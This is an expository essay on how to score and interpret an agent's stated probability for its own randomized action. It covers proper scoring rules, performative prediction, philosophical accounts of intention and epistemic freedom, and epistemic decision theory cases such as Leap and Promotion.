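# Forecasting one's own randomized actions: truthfulness and scoring when any stated probability can be made true

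## The problem: reporting the odds of an action one will draw oneself

A self-forecast is a probability that an agent states for one of its own future actions. Such forecasts are useful to anyone who has to prepare for what others will do, such as a shuttle bus company that wants to know how many people intend to ride to a big event. The theory of how to reward probability forecasts was developed for events that the forecaster only observes, especially the weather. But an agent can affect whether its self-forecast is right, and if it can randomize, it can make any stated probability true by taking the action with that probability.

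An agent must go Left or Right at a fork. Someone asks it beforehand how likely it is to go Left, and it answers "30% Left". At the fork, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and goes Left if the number is below 0.3, Right otherwise. Its answer was accurate, but 80% would have been just as accurate with a cutoff of 0.8, and so would 5% with a cutoff of 0.05. Neither the fork nor the agent's evidence made 30% the correct answer before the agent gave it.

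### Scoring a forecast of the weather

A forecaster states a probability p that it will rain tomorrow. A *scoring rule*, a formula that the forecaster and the scorer both know in advance, turns p and the outcome x (1 if it rains, 0 if it stays dry) into a score. The Brier score is -(p - x)², so the highest possible score is 0, which a forecaster gets by being certain and right. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln p if it rains and ln(1 - p) if it does not. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting tournament Good Judgement Open evaluates its participants with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Some authors drop the minus sign and treat the score as a penalty, but here a higher score is better.

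Let q be the actual probability of rain, and suppose the forecaster knows it to be 0.3. The expected score S(p,q) is the average payment for reporting p when the event has probability q. For the Brier score, S(p,q) = -q(1 - p)² - (1 - q)p². The table gives the expected score of several reports under the Brier score, the logarithmic score and a naive "linear" rule that pays the forecaster the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

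| Report p (rain has probability 0.3) | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.30 | minus infinity | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | -0.25 | -0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | -0.21 | -0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | -0.25 | -0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | -0.57 | -1.64 | 0.34 |

A forecaster that believes the probability of rain is 0.3 does best by reporting 0.3 under the Brier and logarithmic scores, but by reporting 0 under the linear rule. The choice of formula matters because a rule that looks reasonable, as the linear rule does, can still reward exaggeration. In the standard definition, given by Gneiting and Raftery (2005) in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is *proper* if a forecaster maximizes the expected score by reporting the distribution from which the outcome really comes, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well.

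The Brier score qualifies because its expected value can also be written as S(p,q) = -q(1 - q) - (p - q)². The first term depends only on the weather, which the forecaster cannot affect. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p = q.

All this assumes a forecaster who cares about the average payment and not its spread. A Brier report of 0.5 pays -0.25 whether or not the event happens, and a cautious forecaster might prefer that certainty to the gamble of an honest 0.3. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule can be proper for a risk-neutral forecaster but not for a risk-averse one. It also cites a fix for cases where the scorer knows the forecaster's utility function, which is to pay the sum of money whose utility equals the score. This conversion lets us treat the problem of one's own draw separately from the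 problem of risk.

Strict properness also has a geometric description, which is more useful once the forecaster has some influence on the event. Define the honest-report score G(p) = S(p,p), which is the expected score of an accurate report. For the Brier score, G(p) = -p(1 - p), which is 0 at both ends and falls to -0.25 at one half. A report of 0.3 scores -0.49 if it rains and -0.09 if it stays dry, so if the probability of rain is q, its expected score is -0.09 - 0.40q, a straight line in q. That line touches the curve G at q = 0.3 and runs below it everywhere else. The height of the curve at any q is the expected score of an accurate report, so the gap between curve and line is the expected score lost by reporting 0.3 when the true probability is q. Every strictly proper rule has this structure, with a strictly convex curve G (one that lies above each touching line except at the point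 of contact) and one touching line for each report. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) used convex analysis to generalize an earlier characterization of the proper rules by the computer scientist John McCarthy.

In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the starting point of his 1956 paper, *Measures of the Value of Information*, as a weatherman whom a client pays according to the probabilities he announced and the weather that came. The first problem was to find a payment rule that would lead the weatherman to reveal his actual subjective probabilities. The paper explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the predicted event, an assumption that Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. The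 assumption is reasonable for weather, but an agent forecasting its own turn at a fork violates it completely, because the agent itself makes the turn.

### When the report changes the odds

Many forecasts lie between those extremes. A published prediction about a stock, an election or an epidemic reaches people who then behave differently. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe this with a function f, where q = f(p) is the probability of the event once the forecaster has reported p. They assume that the forecaster knows f and the person paying for the forecast does not. The forecaster's expected score is then S(p, f(p)). A report p is accurate if f(p) = p, which makes it a *fixed point* of f, or a self-fulfilling report.

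The number of such reports depends on the shape of this response function. The next table shows the actual probability that results from each of six reports in four situations.

| Report p | Rain | Epidemic warning | Bank run | Agent's own draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.8 |
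| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

For rain, f is constant. One report is accurate, and the ordinary theory applies without change.

The epidemic warning is a stylized example from Boeken and colleagues. If the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, the authorities impose social distancing, and the actual probability becomes 0. Otherwise they do nothing, and it becomes 1. No forecast is therefore correct. A forecaster evaluated by the Brier score would do best to report 0.5, although the actual probability would then be 1. An agent at the fork could frustrate a forecaster in the same way if it heard each prediction and did the opposite. The cause is the sudden jump in the response at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that, by Brouwer's theorem, a continuous response function has at least one fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting probability.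 If the probability of many cases fell smoothly as the forecast rose, say as f(p) = 1 - p, then a forecast of 0.5 would be accurate.

Their example is a bank run. A newspaper publishes the probability that depositors will rush to withdraw their money, and readers decide what to do with theirs partly based on that number. If the newspaper prints p, the probability of a run becomes f(p) = p - (3/2)(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9). This response function has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper can truthfully report that a run is unlikely or that it is nearly certain, because printing either probability makes it correct. A report of 0.6 would also be accurate, but it is unstable. If the newspaper kept revising its figure to match the probability that its last figure had produced, it would move from 0.5 to 0.48 and continue down towards 0.1, or from 0.7 to 0.72 and continue up towards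 0.9. It would stay at 0.6 only if it printed exactly that number. Accuracy narrows the choice to three numbers but gives no reason to prefer one of them, although depositors care a good deal which one the newspaper prints.

At the fork, an agent that always draws at the odds it has reported has the response function f(p) = p. Every point is a fixed point, so requiring accuracy rules out no report, whereas it allows only one report for rain and three for the bank.

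*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a forecast's influence by letting the probability of an event move from a starting value towards the forecast. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the strength of this movement. With a starting value of 0.3, a report of p produces an actual probability of f(p) = αp + 0.3(1 - α), so the report's error is (1 - α) times its distance from 0.3. At α = 0 the forecast has no effect. At α = 0.9 a report of 0.8 produces an actual probability of 0.75, and a scorer would need many cases to detect the error of 0.05. Errors shrink gradually as α approaches 1, but as long as α is below 1, only a report of 0.3 is exactly accurate. At α = 1, which is the case of a forecaster who draws the action at the reported odds, every report is exactly accurate.

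### Two reasons for being unsure what one will do

An agent might report "30% Left" without intending to draw a random number. It may have decided to go Left if it rains and Right if it stays dry, and think rain has a probability of 0.3. It is then uncertain about its action because it is uncertain about the weather. An agent that draws a random number isn't missing information of this kind, and creates the uncertainty on purpose.

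The two sources often mix. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) describes a worker who will take a photograph for a client tomorrow, either by day or by night, and must declare today how likely each is. She thinks the probability of sunshine is 0.7, of cloud 0.2 and of rain 0.1. She plans to work by day if it is sunny, work by night if it rains, and flip a coin if it is cloudy. Her probability of working by day is therefore 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8. If she decides to work by day when it is cloudy too, the probability rises to 0.9, though she has learned nothing new about the weather.

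Only the part of the declared probability that comes from the weather can be wrong in the usual way. If the true probabilities were 0.5 for sun, 0.2 for cloud and 0.3 for rain, the worker with the coin would work by day with probability 0.6, and her sincere declaration of 0.8 would be wrong. A better meteorologist could have corrected her about the weather, but her odds for the coin could be wrong only if it was biased or she would not abide by it. The pure draw is therefore the sharper test case for truthfulness, because when an agent reports odds that rest on outside events, whether the report is true still depends on something the agent did not choose.

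The problem assumes that the agent has *full control*, meaning that it can give its action any probability between 0 and 1, whatever it has reported. This is easy in theory with a *randomizer*, an outside source of random numbers, but real agents may not manage it. Foster (2026) tested six language models in *Do Language Models Mix?* and found that none reliably acted with the probabilities given in its instructions unless it had a randomizer.

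### One choice or two

The response function f(p) = p can describe two different agents. One is a machine that takes the reported number as an input and draws its action with exactly that probability. Its only choice is what to report, and the report sets the odds, so it cannot misreport them, even if it picks the number for bad reasons.

The other agent separately chooses what probability of going Left to state and what probability to act on. It may state 0.3 and then go Left with probability 0.3, 0.9 or 0. Oka and colleagues model their worker this way. The worker picks a declaration and a strategy, and counts as truthful when the strategy yields the declared odds. For this agent, f(p) = p is a policy it can adopt or abandon, and no fact about the world forces it to hold. Full control in the sense just defined belongs to this agent, and only this agent can state one probability and deliberately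 act on another.

The distinction matters for scoring because strict properness applies only to reports for a fixed q. It guarantees that someone who will go Left with probability 0.3 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.3. It does not guarantee which odds the agent will choose when they can choose those too, and proper scores favor extreme odds.

The Left/Right case raises two questions that the weather forecaster never had to separate. The first is what truthfulness requires of the agent when there was no fact about its action for the report to match. Accuracy seems to be part of the answer, at least for an agent that chooses its report and its odds separately, but any number from 0 to 1 can be accurate. The agent might state the number as a prediction, as an announcement of a decision already taken, or as a commitment to odds it would not otherwise have used.

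The other question is what the scorer should measure. Two agents might both report "30% Left". One draws Left with probability 0.3 and happens to go Right. The other had already decided to go Right and said 30% to seem undecided. The scorer sees the same report and action from each, so the Brier score gives both -0.09. If the scorer wants to reward the agent that meant what it said, it has to measure something other than how well one stated probability fits one action. It has to choose between measuring the agent's knowledge of itself, its reliability in carrying out stated odds, and the odds themselves.

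## What truthfulness can mean: forecast, decision or promise

A weather forecaster who wants to be truthful knows which number to aim for, even if it is hard to find. An agent that controls its own odds seems to have no such target:

1. A report is truthful if the stated probability equals the probability that the agent assigns to the action, given that it makes the report.
2. Under full control, the agent can make any number pass this test.
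3. A norm that every option can satisfy cannot choose among the options.

So truthfulness does not determine which number the agent should report.

The first premise must include the words "given that it makes the report". Suppose an agent will randomize using whatever probability of going Left it states, and thinks it is equally likely to say 30% or 80%. Before it speaks, its probability of going Left is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. If truthfulness meant reporting that earlier figure, "30% Left" would be untruthful, even though it would give listeners the right odds. Listeners act after hearing the report, so they need the probability given that report.

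### Three agents who say "30% Left"

Three agents at the fork each say they will go Left with probability 0.3. The *planner* decided on that probability yesterday and is reporting its plan. The *matcher* had not thought about the odds until someone asked. It says the first number that occurs to it, then sets its cutoff at 0.3. The *bluffer* always meant to go Right, and does so every time.

By the first premise, the planner and the matcher are truthful, because given their reports each assigns 0.3 to going Left. The bluffer assigns 0, so it is not truthful. The matcher said the first number that came to mind, which would be careless in a weather forecaster because listeners would usually get the wrong odds, but the matcher's listeners get the right ones. The definition is good enough if the point of truthfulness is to protect the listener, but too weak if the point is to report something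 the agent already knew about itself, since the matcher had no such knowledge to report.

The second premise is true of the matcher, which could have said 80% and drawn at 0.8. For the planner, it depends on what we hold fixed. As long as the planner keeps yesterday's plan, only "30%" passes the test, and it can truthfully say "80%" only by changing the plan. Similarly, a bluffer who is determined to go Right can truthfully report only 0%. Full control lets an agent make any number true, but it doesn't guarantee that the number the agent states is true.

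That affects how much the third premise proves. Each case can be plotted on a square with the stated probability p along the bottom and the actual probability q up the side. Accurate reports lie on the diagonal, where p = q. The planner and the matcher are both at (0.3, 0.3), and the bluffer is below them at (0.3, 0). For rain, the weather fixes q, so only one report is truthful. An agent with full control over q can reach any point on the diagonal, and truthfulness does not determine which one it should choose. But the agent can also choose a point off the diagonal, which would be untruthful. The argument therefore shows that truthfulness does not settle which number to report, but it does not show that such an agent cannot lie. The exception is a machine whose report automatically sets its odds, because all its reports are accurate.

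The planner and the matcher are at the same point on the square, but only the planner's report reveals something that existed before the report was made. If nobody had asked, the planner would still have gone Left with probability 0.3, whereas the matcher has no probability that would have applied without the question. No record of their turns could distinguish them, because over a thousand trips at these odds each would go Left about 300 times. The bluffer is much easier to catch, since an agent that really goes Left 30% of the time has a probability of only about 0.03 of going Right ten times in a row.

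Whether the difference matters depends on why someone wants the forecast. A shuttle company deciding how many buses to send needs the odds, which the matcher can supply as well as the planner. A psychologist testing whether agents know their own dispositions would learn only from the planner.

### Predicting an action and intending it

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is a standard source for the distinction between predicting that one will do something and expressing an intention to do it. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, illustrates it with a match. You might predict that you will lose because your opponent is better than you, or you might decide to throw the match, perhaps to save your strength. In both cases you expect to lose, but you have answered different questions. Evidence about your opponent bears on whether you *will* lose, whereas the wish to save your strength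 bears on *whether to* lose. Hieronymi argues that this difference in reasons separates a prediction from a decision.

"30% Left" can be a prediction or a decision. An agent might predict 30% because it has noticed itself going Left on about three mornings in ten. An agent that chose the odds would instead explain why it wanted them, for example to make itself hard to follow.

The two uses of the sentence also call for different corrections when the stated probability doesn't match what the agent does. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, recall Anscombe's point that beliefs and intentions have opposite "directions of fit": a belief should fit the world, while an intention should bring the world to fit it. If the agent with the morning habit discovers that it goes Left half the time, it should change its figure to 50%, but if the planner discovers the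 same thing, it can keep its figure and repair its randomizer. So one way to find out how an agent means its number is to ask whether it would change the number or its behavior.

The matcher seems to form an intention by stating it, and some philosophers think all decisions are like this. This makes the matcher's sentence harder to classify, because it is neither a prediction from evidence nor a report of an earlier intention.

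### Statements that come true because someone makes them

In *Epistemic freedom*, Velleman (1989) uses the title phrase to mean the freedom to affirm any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong. The matcher has an unusual degree of this freedom. "30% Left" and "80% Left" cannot both be right about the same draw, but either would be right if the matcher said it, as would any number in between.

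Velleman's larger aim is to explain what a decision is and why people feel free when they make one. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates Velleman's account with the example of Tamsin, who has some desire to go to bed and some desire to stay up reading, and is wondering which to do. According to Velleman, she also has a standing desire, perhaps unconscious, to know what she is doing as she begins to do it, and this gives her a motive to do what she expects to do. If she comes to believe that she will stay up, the extra motive may be enough to make her do so. A belief that she will go to bed would work the same way. For Velleman, her decision is a belief of this kind, which she holds knowing that it will make itself true. As soon as she has the belief, she has evidence for it.

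In an example Velleman adapts from Anscombe, a doctor predicts where a nurse will take a patient. The doctor may know where the patient will go. Still, if he named a different destination (within reason), that prediction would be correct instead, and Velleman concludes that the doctor is entitled to make it. This freedom is compatible with determinism. In the lecture handout *Free Will XV*, Holton quotes Velleman's contrast between a future that is open because the laws of nature do not settle it and one that is open because we need not describe it in any one particular way to describe it correctly. The matcher could be free in the second sense even if its past had determined that it would say 30%.

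The agent must know, though, that its statement would come true. If Tamsin has evidence that someone has glued her to her armchair, she is not entitled to say that she will go to bed. The same limit applies to probabilities, so an agent that can turn either way but has no dependable source of randomness may be entitled to say "I will go Left" or "I will go Right", but not "30% Left". The language models that Foster tested without a randomizer were in roughly this position.

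The decision theorist James Joyce defends a variant in which the self-fulfilling belief is about the decision, not the act. On his view, for Tamsin to believe, while deliberating, that she decides to go to bed *is* for her to decide it, much as saying "I promise" is promising. In the passages that Liu and Price quote, Joyce says that her confidence in "I decide to go to bed" rises and falls with how attractive bed looks compared with the alternative, and that deliberation usually ends when she becomes certain one way or the other. He argues that beliefs about one's own decision are self-fulfilling, so every increase in confidence supplies evidence for itself. On his account, this distinguishes them from wishful thinking, such as becoming more confident of sunshine because one wants it.

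Joyce limits this freedom to acts that the agent is deliberating about now, and excludes acts that will result from later deliberation. The limit matters for self-forecasts because the agent states its probability before it reaches the fork, and a matcher's statement makes itself true only if the matcher sticks to it. If the agent is going to reconsider its odds at the fork, "30% Left" doesn't settle them and becomes a forecast of what a later self will choose. Frank Ramsey, the philosopher who pioneered the measurement of degrees of belief, saw this in 1929. Liu and Price quote his remark that a person can treat a future voluntary action as an intellectual problem ("Shall I be able to keep it up?"), but only by dissociating the future self from the present one.

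### Two criticisms of epistemic freedom

Fernandes objects, first, that people would have epistemic freedom over the wrong beliefs. Suppose Tamsin's partner tells her that she will go to bed. She trusts the prediction, and believing it gives her the extra motive, so she goes to bed when she would otherwise have stayed up. She may know that her belief is self-fulfilling, but she formed it on evidence, as she might form a belief about anybody else. If being free to believe either thing explained why decisions feel free, this belief should feel just as free. An agent at the fork could likewise adopt 30% because a trusted friend had predicted it. That figure would come true as surely as the matcher's does, but the agent would have accepted it as information rather than chosen it.

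Fernandes's second criticism is that a belief isn't justified beforehand just because it would be justified once formed. Tamsin's son Carlo is thinking about what Santa will bring him. He has learned from earlier years that he gets whatever present he expects, within reason. (His mother finds out what he expects and buys it.) If he believed that he would get a toy bear, he would be right and would have good grounds for the belief. But he now has no more reason to expect a bear than any other present he could get by expecting it, so Fernandes denies that he is justified in picking one and believing he will get it. She adds that his mistake about Santa isn't to blame, because the same would be true if he found out what his mother does.

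Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, traces the trouble to two aims that normally go together, having a true belief and finding out what is true. Suppose a millionaire offers you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. If you believe you will be one, you will, and if you believe you won't, you won't. Either belief achieves the first aim, but knowing that either would be correct doesn't help you find out whether you will be a millionaire. Antill compares this with a choice between lemonade and iced tea. Both drinks may be equally good for thirst, so thirst can justify taking either. But a proposition and its denial cannot both be true, so a consideration that supports them equally does not show that either is true.

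*Epistemic freedom revisited* (Antill 2018), the published article drawn from this work, points out in a note that one can state the same puzzle for degrees of belief and objective probabilities. The puzzle takes this form at the fork and in the philosopher Hilary Greaves's Leap case, where a jumper's chance of clearing a chasm equals his confidence that he will.

Antill's distinction helps explain why the emptiness argument works. An agent that asks itself "What are the odds that I will go Left?" before it has chosen any odds is certain to reach a correct answer but has no evidence to base it on. Neither criticism shows that the matcher does anything wrong, because both concern an agent that forms a belief before it has evidence for it. The matcher can instead choose 0.3 first, as one chooses lemonade, and then report those odds, with its own decision as evidence.

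Antill thinks such questions can be answered. In his view, a person whose belief will bring about its own truth should believe in the best outcome available, and believing anything else is an epistemic mistake. A hungry child ought to believe that she will be fed, if believing it will prompt a parent to feed her. Applied to the fork, this view implies that an agent pursuing truth should settle on the odds with the best consequences. That seems too strict a standard for truthful reporting. Suppose that 30% Left leads to a traffic jam and 50% would avoid it. An agent that says 30% and keeps to it has chosen badly, but it has given its listeners the right odds and deceived nobody. Antill's thesis is about what to believe, so one could accept it and still distinguish a bad choice of odds from an untrue report of them.

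### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

The first premise of the emptiness argument assumes that an agent can assign a probability to its own action. Some philosophers deny that it can do so while still choosing. Their slogan, from Isaac Levi, is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Wolfgang Spohn had taken a similar view in 1977, writing that probably anyone would find it absurd to suppose that people have subjective probabilities for things they can bring about as they please.

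Levi's main argument is about betting. Suppose an agent can go Left or Right and slightly prefers Left. Someone offers it a ticket that pays $10 if it goes Left. It can buy the ticket and then go Left, so it gains by buying at any price below $10. If we measure degrees of belief by the prices people will pay for bets, the agent's probability of going Left is 1. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, concludes that the agent is certain it will not go Right. Going Right is then not a serious possibility for it, and so not one of its options. The same reasoning applies whenever one option is worse than another, so a rational agent would never have a worse option to reject and would have no use for the principles of rational choice.

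To avoid this, Levi refuses to assign probabilities to the options an agent is choosing among. He and Spohn hold that such probabilities play no useful role in deliberation, because we have no other use for them once we stop using them to work out the value of bets. Levi does not claim that they are always incoherent.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, blamed the measuring method. He argued that if offering a bet would change the probability of an event, we cannot read the probability off the bet, but there may still be a probability. Joyce makes the same reply. Fernandes suggests that someone who is still undecided can estimate what she will do from how committed she feels, and use these probabilities to make other plans. These replies seem right about belief, but they leave a practical difficulty for anyone who wants to reward self-forecasts.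 A score is also a reward that depends on what the agent does, and the ticket example shows that such a reward can change the probability it was meant to reveal.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis outright. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote several of his objections, including a case about wine. You now give a probability of one half to choosing red wine with dinner, and you know that at seven o'clock you will be deliberating about it. A widely held principle requires your present probability to equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have later. If deliberation wipes out your probability at seven, you have no later probability to average. Other events would lose their probabilities too. Hájek imagines choosing between Italy and Iraq for a holiday, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has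 no probability for going to Iraq, he can have none for her worrying. He also finds it odd that onlookers may assign a probability to his choice when he, who has better evidence about himself, may not.

Liu and Price reply that gaps of this kind are common and harmless. For example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but at lunch she learned something new and is now thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, and she has no new figure until she has finished. A constable who missed the new evidence can have a settled opinion in the meantime because he knows less than she does.

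Liu and Price also argue that much of the dispute is about words. Ramsey treated an intention as something other than a belief, so in his system an agent who is still choosing has no degree of belief about the choice. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief, so he says that deliberation "mandates" prediction. Yet both distinguish propositions whose truth we try to discover from propositions we can make true. Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore evidence about what it is likely to do, which he calls the *evidential autonomy thesis*. Liu and Price regard this as essentially Levi's thesis in different words.

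They go further than Joyce, who says that the agent *may* ignore the evidence. They think that an agent who is deliberating does not weigh such evidence at all. Self-fulfilment alone cannot explain this, and they illustrate why with a coin that has "The result is Heads" on one face and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever statement is visible after the toss is correct, but that gives nobody a reason to ignore evidence about the toss beforehand. The difference, they argue, is that a person who asks herself "What am I going to do now?" normally answers by considering what to do, so she looks at the reasons for acting and not at the evidence about her habits.

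Hieronymi's examples suggest that not all of the disagreement is verbal. Suppose your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust their judgment enough to be confident of it too. You have not yet decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as your friend predicts you will. As you come to see them that way, your trust in the prediction will probably grow, and nothing forces you to suspend it. Hieronymi concludes that you can be certain of a decision and still have to make it, provided you also believe that the outcome depends on the decision. This directly challenges Levi, who requires every option to remain a serious possibility until the agent has chosen. The challenge seems convincing, but it doesn't affect the weaker point, accepted by all these writers, that predicting a decision is not the same as making it.

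### Choosing the odds and waiting for the draw

An agent that randomizes can try to predict both the odds it will choose and the action that will result. The dispute is only about the first. Levi would say that while the agent is choosing its odds, it should have no probability for "I will choose 0.3", and Joyce would say that it may have a self-fulfilling one. Even if the matcher predicted from past experience that it would name a low number, it would still have to choose a number.

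Once the agent has chosen 0.3, it waits for a random number and cannot control whether that number will fall below 0.3. Going Left is now a chance event with a probability of 0.3, like a result in roulette. Levi agrees that someone who has no control over which of two acts will occur may assign probabilities to them and bet accordingly. A ticket that pays $10 if the agent goes Left is therefore worth $3 to it. Even someone who thinks that deliberation crowds out prediction can accept these odds as a prediction if the agent states them while waiting for the draw.

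Hieronymi mentions a patient with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of developing into a terminal illness, whatever the patient does. Like the patient, the waiting agent cannot influence the result. But the patient had to learn the probability from doctors, who could be wrong, whereas the agent chose it.

All of this assumes that the agent lets the draw decide. Suppose it holds the $10 ticket, draws 0.62, and notices that it could go Left anyway. Unless it has some reason to respect the draw, it will go Left and collect the money. The agent is then choosing its turn again, and "30%" describes only the random number. Levi's betting argument therefore identifies a real condition on randomized self-forecasts, which is that the agent must not reconsider between the draw and the turn. It could meet this condition because it is firm or indifferent, or because its report was binding and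 left it no choice.

An agent may know that it lacks this firmness. For example, an agent that dislikes going Left might obey only half of the draws that tell it to. With a cutoff of 0.3, it goes Left with probability 0.15, so a report of "30%" sincerely expresses what it is trying to do but is twice the true probability. If this agent always used its stated number as its cutoff, its response function would be f(p) = p/2, and the only accurate report would be 0. It can correct for this by setting the cutoff at twice the number it reports, so that a cutoff of 0.6 makes "30% Left" accurate. But even with a cutoff of 1 it would go Left only half the time, so no report above 50% can be accurate, and the second premise of the emptiness argument fails for this agent.

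Hieronymi calls cases like this "unhappy". Her example is the familiar one of Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to write a review but predicts that he won't. He might make a side bet to raise the stakes, or decline the invitation to review. Either way, he plans around his own weakness, as the agent does when it sets a cutoff of 0.6 to go Left 30% of the time.

### Four things a self-forecast could match

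A stated probability can therefore be called "truthful" in several senses, depending on what it is compared with. In each row of the table, an agent says "30% Left" but violates the standard named in the first column.

| The stated probability should match | A violation |
|---|---|
| A prior disposition | The agent had been going to draw at 0.8. It says 30% and then draws at 0.3. |
| The present plan | The agent says 30% while it intends always to go Right. |
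| The actual odds | The agent sets its cutoff at 0.3, but a fault in the randomizer makes it go Left with probability 0.4. |
| A promise, which the agent keeps | The agent promises 30% and means it. Later it changes its mind and always goes Right. |

Of the four standards, only matching a *prior disposition* can supply a probability that doesn't depend on the agent's present choice. The planner meets this standard. The matcher can neither meet nor violate it, because it had no disposition to any particular odds. Requiring it of every self-forecast would be too strict, because an agent that changes its mind before answering and then does exactly what it said would count as untruthful. The standard makes more sense when someone has asked specifically what the agent was going to do anyway.

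A stated probability is sincere if it matches the agent's *present plan*. The planner and the matcher are both sincere, and so is the agent with the faulty randomizer, since it doesn't know about the fault. The bluffer is insincere, even if it changes its mind at the fork and draws at 0.3 after all, which would make its statement come true.

That bluffer's report would pass the standard of *actual odds*, and the report of the agent with the faulty randomizer would fail it, because this standard doesn't depend on what the agent meant or knew. The definition in the first premise, which uses the probability that the agent itself assigns, lies between sincerity and accuracy. It agrees with sincerity when the agent trusts itself to carry out its plan. Under this definition, the agent that knows it ignores half of its Left draws must report 15% if its cutoff is 0.3.

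A *promise* adds a duty that continues after the agent has spoken. An agent that only mentions its plan in passing can later drop it without having been untruthful, though it may need to correct the number for anyone relying on it. If the agent promised those odds, dropping the plan breaks the promise unless the listener has released it. For example, if a shuttle company cancels its service and tells the agent not to worry about the 30%, the agent can draw at 0.8 without breaking a promise, although its earlier figure no longer matches its odds.

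There are also promises that an agent should not make. Hieronymi discusses Pierre, a character she takes from the philosopher Stephen White. Pierre knows that he is bad at keeping secrets, and she remarks that he should not promise to keep one. Similarly, an agent that expects to override its draws should not promise 30% unless it has found a way to plan around its overrides. If it promised anyway, it would mislead its listener about what to expect, even if it ended up keeping its word.

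## Which credence is rational when believing makes it so

An agent that sincerely says "30% Left" has a *credence*, or degree of belief, of 0.3 that it will go Left. Is that credence rational if any other would have matched the odds just as well? Philosophers have mostly discussed this question using examples of people whose confidence helps or harms their performance. They use the same formulas that people use to pay weather forecasters, but to measure how good a belief is simply as a belief.

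*Epistemic utility theory* is an attempt to derive the rules of rational belief from the value of accuracy. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false. The most popular measure is the Brier score. When written without a minus sign, it measures inaccuracy, so lower is better.

Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain break the laws of probability. Their inaccuracies add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains, while the inaccuracies of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 0.50. Joyce proved in 1998, for a range of accuracy measures, that whenever credences break these laws, some others are more accurate whatever happens. Later proofs supported *conditionalization*, the rule that after learning something you should adopt the credences you previously had on the supposition that it was true. All these arguments compare credences while holding the world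 fixed, so they leave out cases where a credence affects its own accuracy.

### Leap and Promotion

Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) examines such cases. In *Leap*, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and confidence helps him jump. If his credence that he will clear it is x, his chance is also x. In *Promotion*, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she seems to lack confidence, and she is useless at pretending. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance is 1 - x.

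Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, work out both cases with the Brier score. Bob succeeds with probability x, in which case his inaccuracy is (1 - x)², and fails with probability 1 - x, in which case it is x². His expected inaccuracy is therefore x(1 - x)² + (1 - x)x², which simplifies to x(1 - x). Alice succeeds with probability 1 - x and fails with probability x, so her expected inaccuracy is (1 - x)³ + x³.

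| Credence x | Bob's chance | Bob's expected inaccuracy | Alice's chance | Alice's expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A credence of 1/2 matches the chance in both cases and has an expected inaccuracy of 0.25, which is the lowest possible for Alice and the highest possible for Bob. It is the only credence that matches Alice's chance, while any credence Bob adopts matches his.

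The difference comes from the two parts of the expected Brier score. For an event with chance q and a credence x, these are the event's unpredictability, q(1 - q), and the credence's error, (x - q)². Bob's error is always zero, so he improves his accuracy by making his jump more predictable. Alice also becomes more predictable as her credence approaches either extreme, but her error grows faster than her unpredictability falls. When her credence moves from 0.5 to 0.9, her unpredictability falls from 0.25 to 0.09, but her error rises from 0 to 0.64.

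### Evidential and causal versions

Decision theorists disagree about how to evaluate an act that is connected to the state of the world. *Evidential* decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act. *Causal* decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. The epistemic version of each theory treats adopting a credence as the act and accuracy as the agent's only goal.

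In Leap they agree, because Bob's confidence both causes his success and is evidence of it. Both give a credence of x an expected inaccuracy of x(1 - x), so credences of 0 and 1 tie for best.

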